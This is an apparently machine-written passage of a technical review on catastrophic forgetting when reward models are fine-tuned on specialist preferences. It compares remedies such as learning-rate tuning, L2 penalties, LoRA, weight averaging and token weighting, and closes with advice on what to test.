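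In reinforcement learning, a language model's changing answers determine what it trains on next. This can cause forgetting that ordinary reward-model training does not. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* isolated this effect by collecting the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and using them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. For a small Llama model learning to code, the gap between its best and final performance on each problem averaged 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with shuffling. A reward model trained on a fixed, shuffled set of pairs avoids this problem, so remedies designed for the problem may help it less.

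Contradictory labels, however, are a bigger problem for reward models than for language models. Specialists and general annotators may rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders, whereas a language model can learn to calculate stroke risk without unlearning programming. The sequential DPO results suggest that whether new preferences conflict with old ones can determine whether a model forgets at all.

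Remedies that act on a model's weights, such as learning rates, L2 penalties, adapters and weight averaging, carry over because they work with any loss. Token-weighting methods have no direct equivalent, and the obvious substitutes have opposite effects. Suppose the general model gives the specialists' choice a probability of 0.27 on one pair and 0.73 on another. TALR's formula, applied to pairs with its adjustable constant at 0.69, gives them weights of 0.15 and 0.63, so the model learns mostly from pairs it already ranks as the specialists do. LifeAlign's multiplier gives them weights of 0.53 and 0.07, so the model learns mostly from pairs it ranks differently. TALR's formula protects general rankings by teaching less of what the specialists want changed, while LifeAlign's multiplier teaches those changes faster but also gives mislabeled pairs more influence.

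These metrics correspond only loosely to a reward model's accuracy at ranking responses. The large losses after training on MedCalc were in tasks that require writing, such as solving a mathematics problem or following formatting instructions. Lin and colleagues found that the higher learning rate did less harm on multiple-choice tests than on these tasks. Ranking two responses is more like multiple choice, so a reward model might lose much less than 31 points.

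HaluEval offers a more direct comparison because a model has to choose between two answers. Prashant and colleagues tested nine methods on it after teaching the invented facts, and across those methods the change in HaluEval accuracy correlates at 0.87 with the change on general benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it covers one model and one task, and the pattern was less consistent on their other two tasks. HaluEval also has objectively right answers, unlike many preference pairs.

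A model can retain knowledge after fine-tuning but stop applying it in its judgments. *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) distinguishes keeping a general ability from using it within a specialist task, such as doing arithmetic in a legal case. In an example from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised mathematical accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the required format, so a request that needed both could still fail. Similarly, a reward model might still represent the fact that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy but stop lowering the score of a response that recommends it. A team can check for this by fitting a new head to the frozen hidden states, as in the ANCHOR study, but on general pairs. If accuracy recovers, the model kept the information and lost only its effect on the score.

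### What a team can adopt now and what it should test

Tuning the learning rate first carries little risk, since it works with any loss, needs no old data and takes only a few extra runs. The evidence from reward models is consistent with this approach, but indirect. Cheng and colleagues and *HPSv3++* used very low rates and saw little forgetting in most of their tests, but neither reported results at a higher rate. The rate needs to be tuned separately for each remedy, because one that suits full fine-tuning can leave an adapter almost untrained.

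Comparing remedies at equal accuracy on the specialty is also safe advice, because the reason doesn't depend on the type of model. On the invented facts, FINCH, the L2 penalty and LoRA all reached 82 to 84% accuracy, so comparing their general losses is fair.

LoRA, weight averaging and TALR ranked in a different order in two studies of language models of similar size. Reward models also differ from language models in their loss and output, so there is no reason to expect the order to be more stable for them. The methods need to be compared directly on reward models.

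The theory that ties retention to the share of replayed data may not hold for a ranking loss, so a share that worked for a language model is only a starting point for a reward model. A team should try at least one smaller and one larger value.
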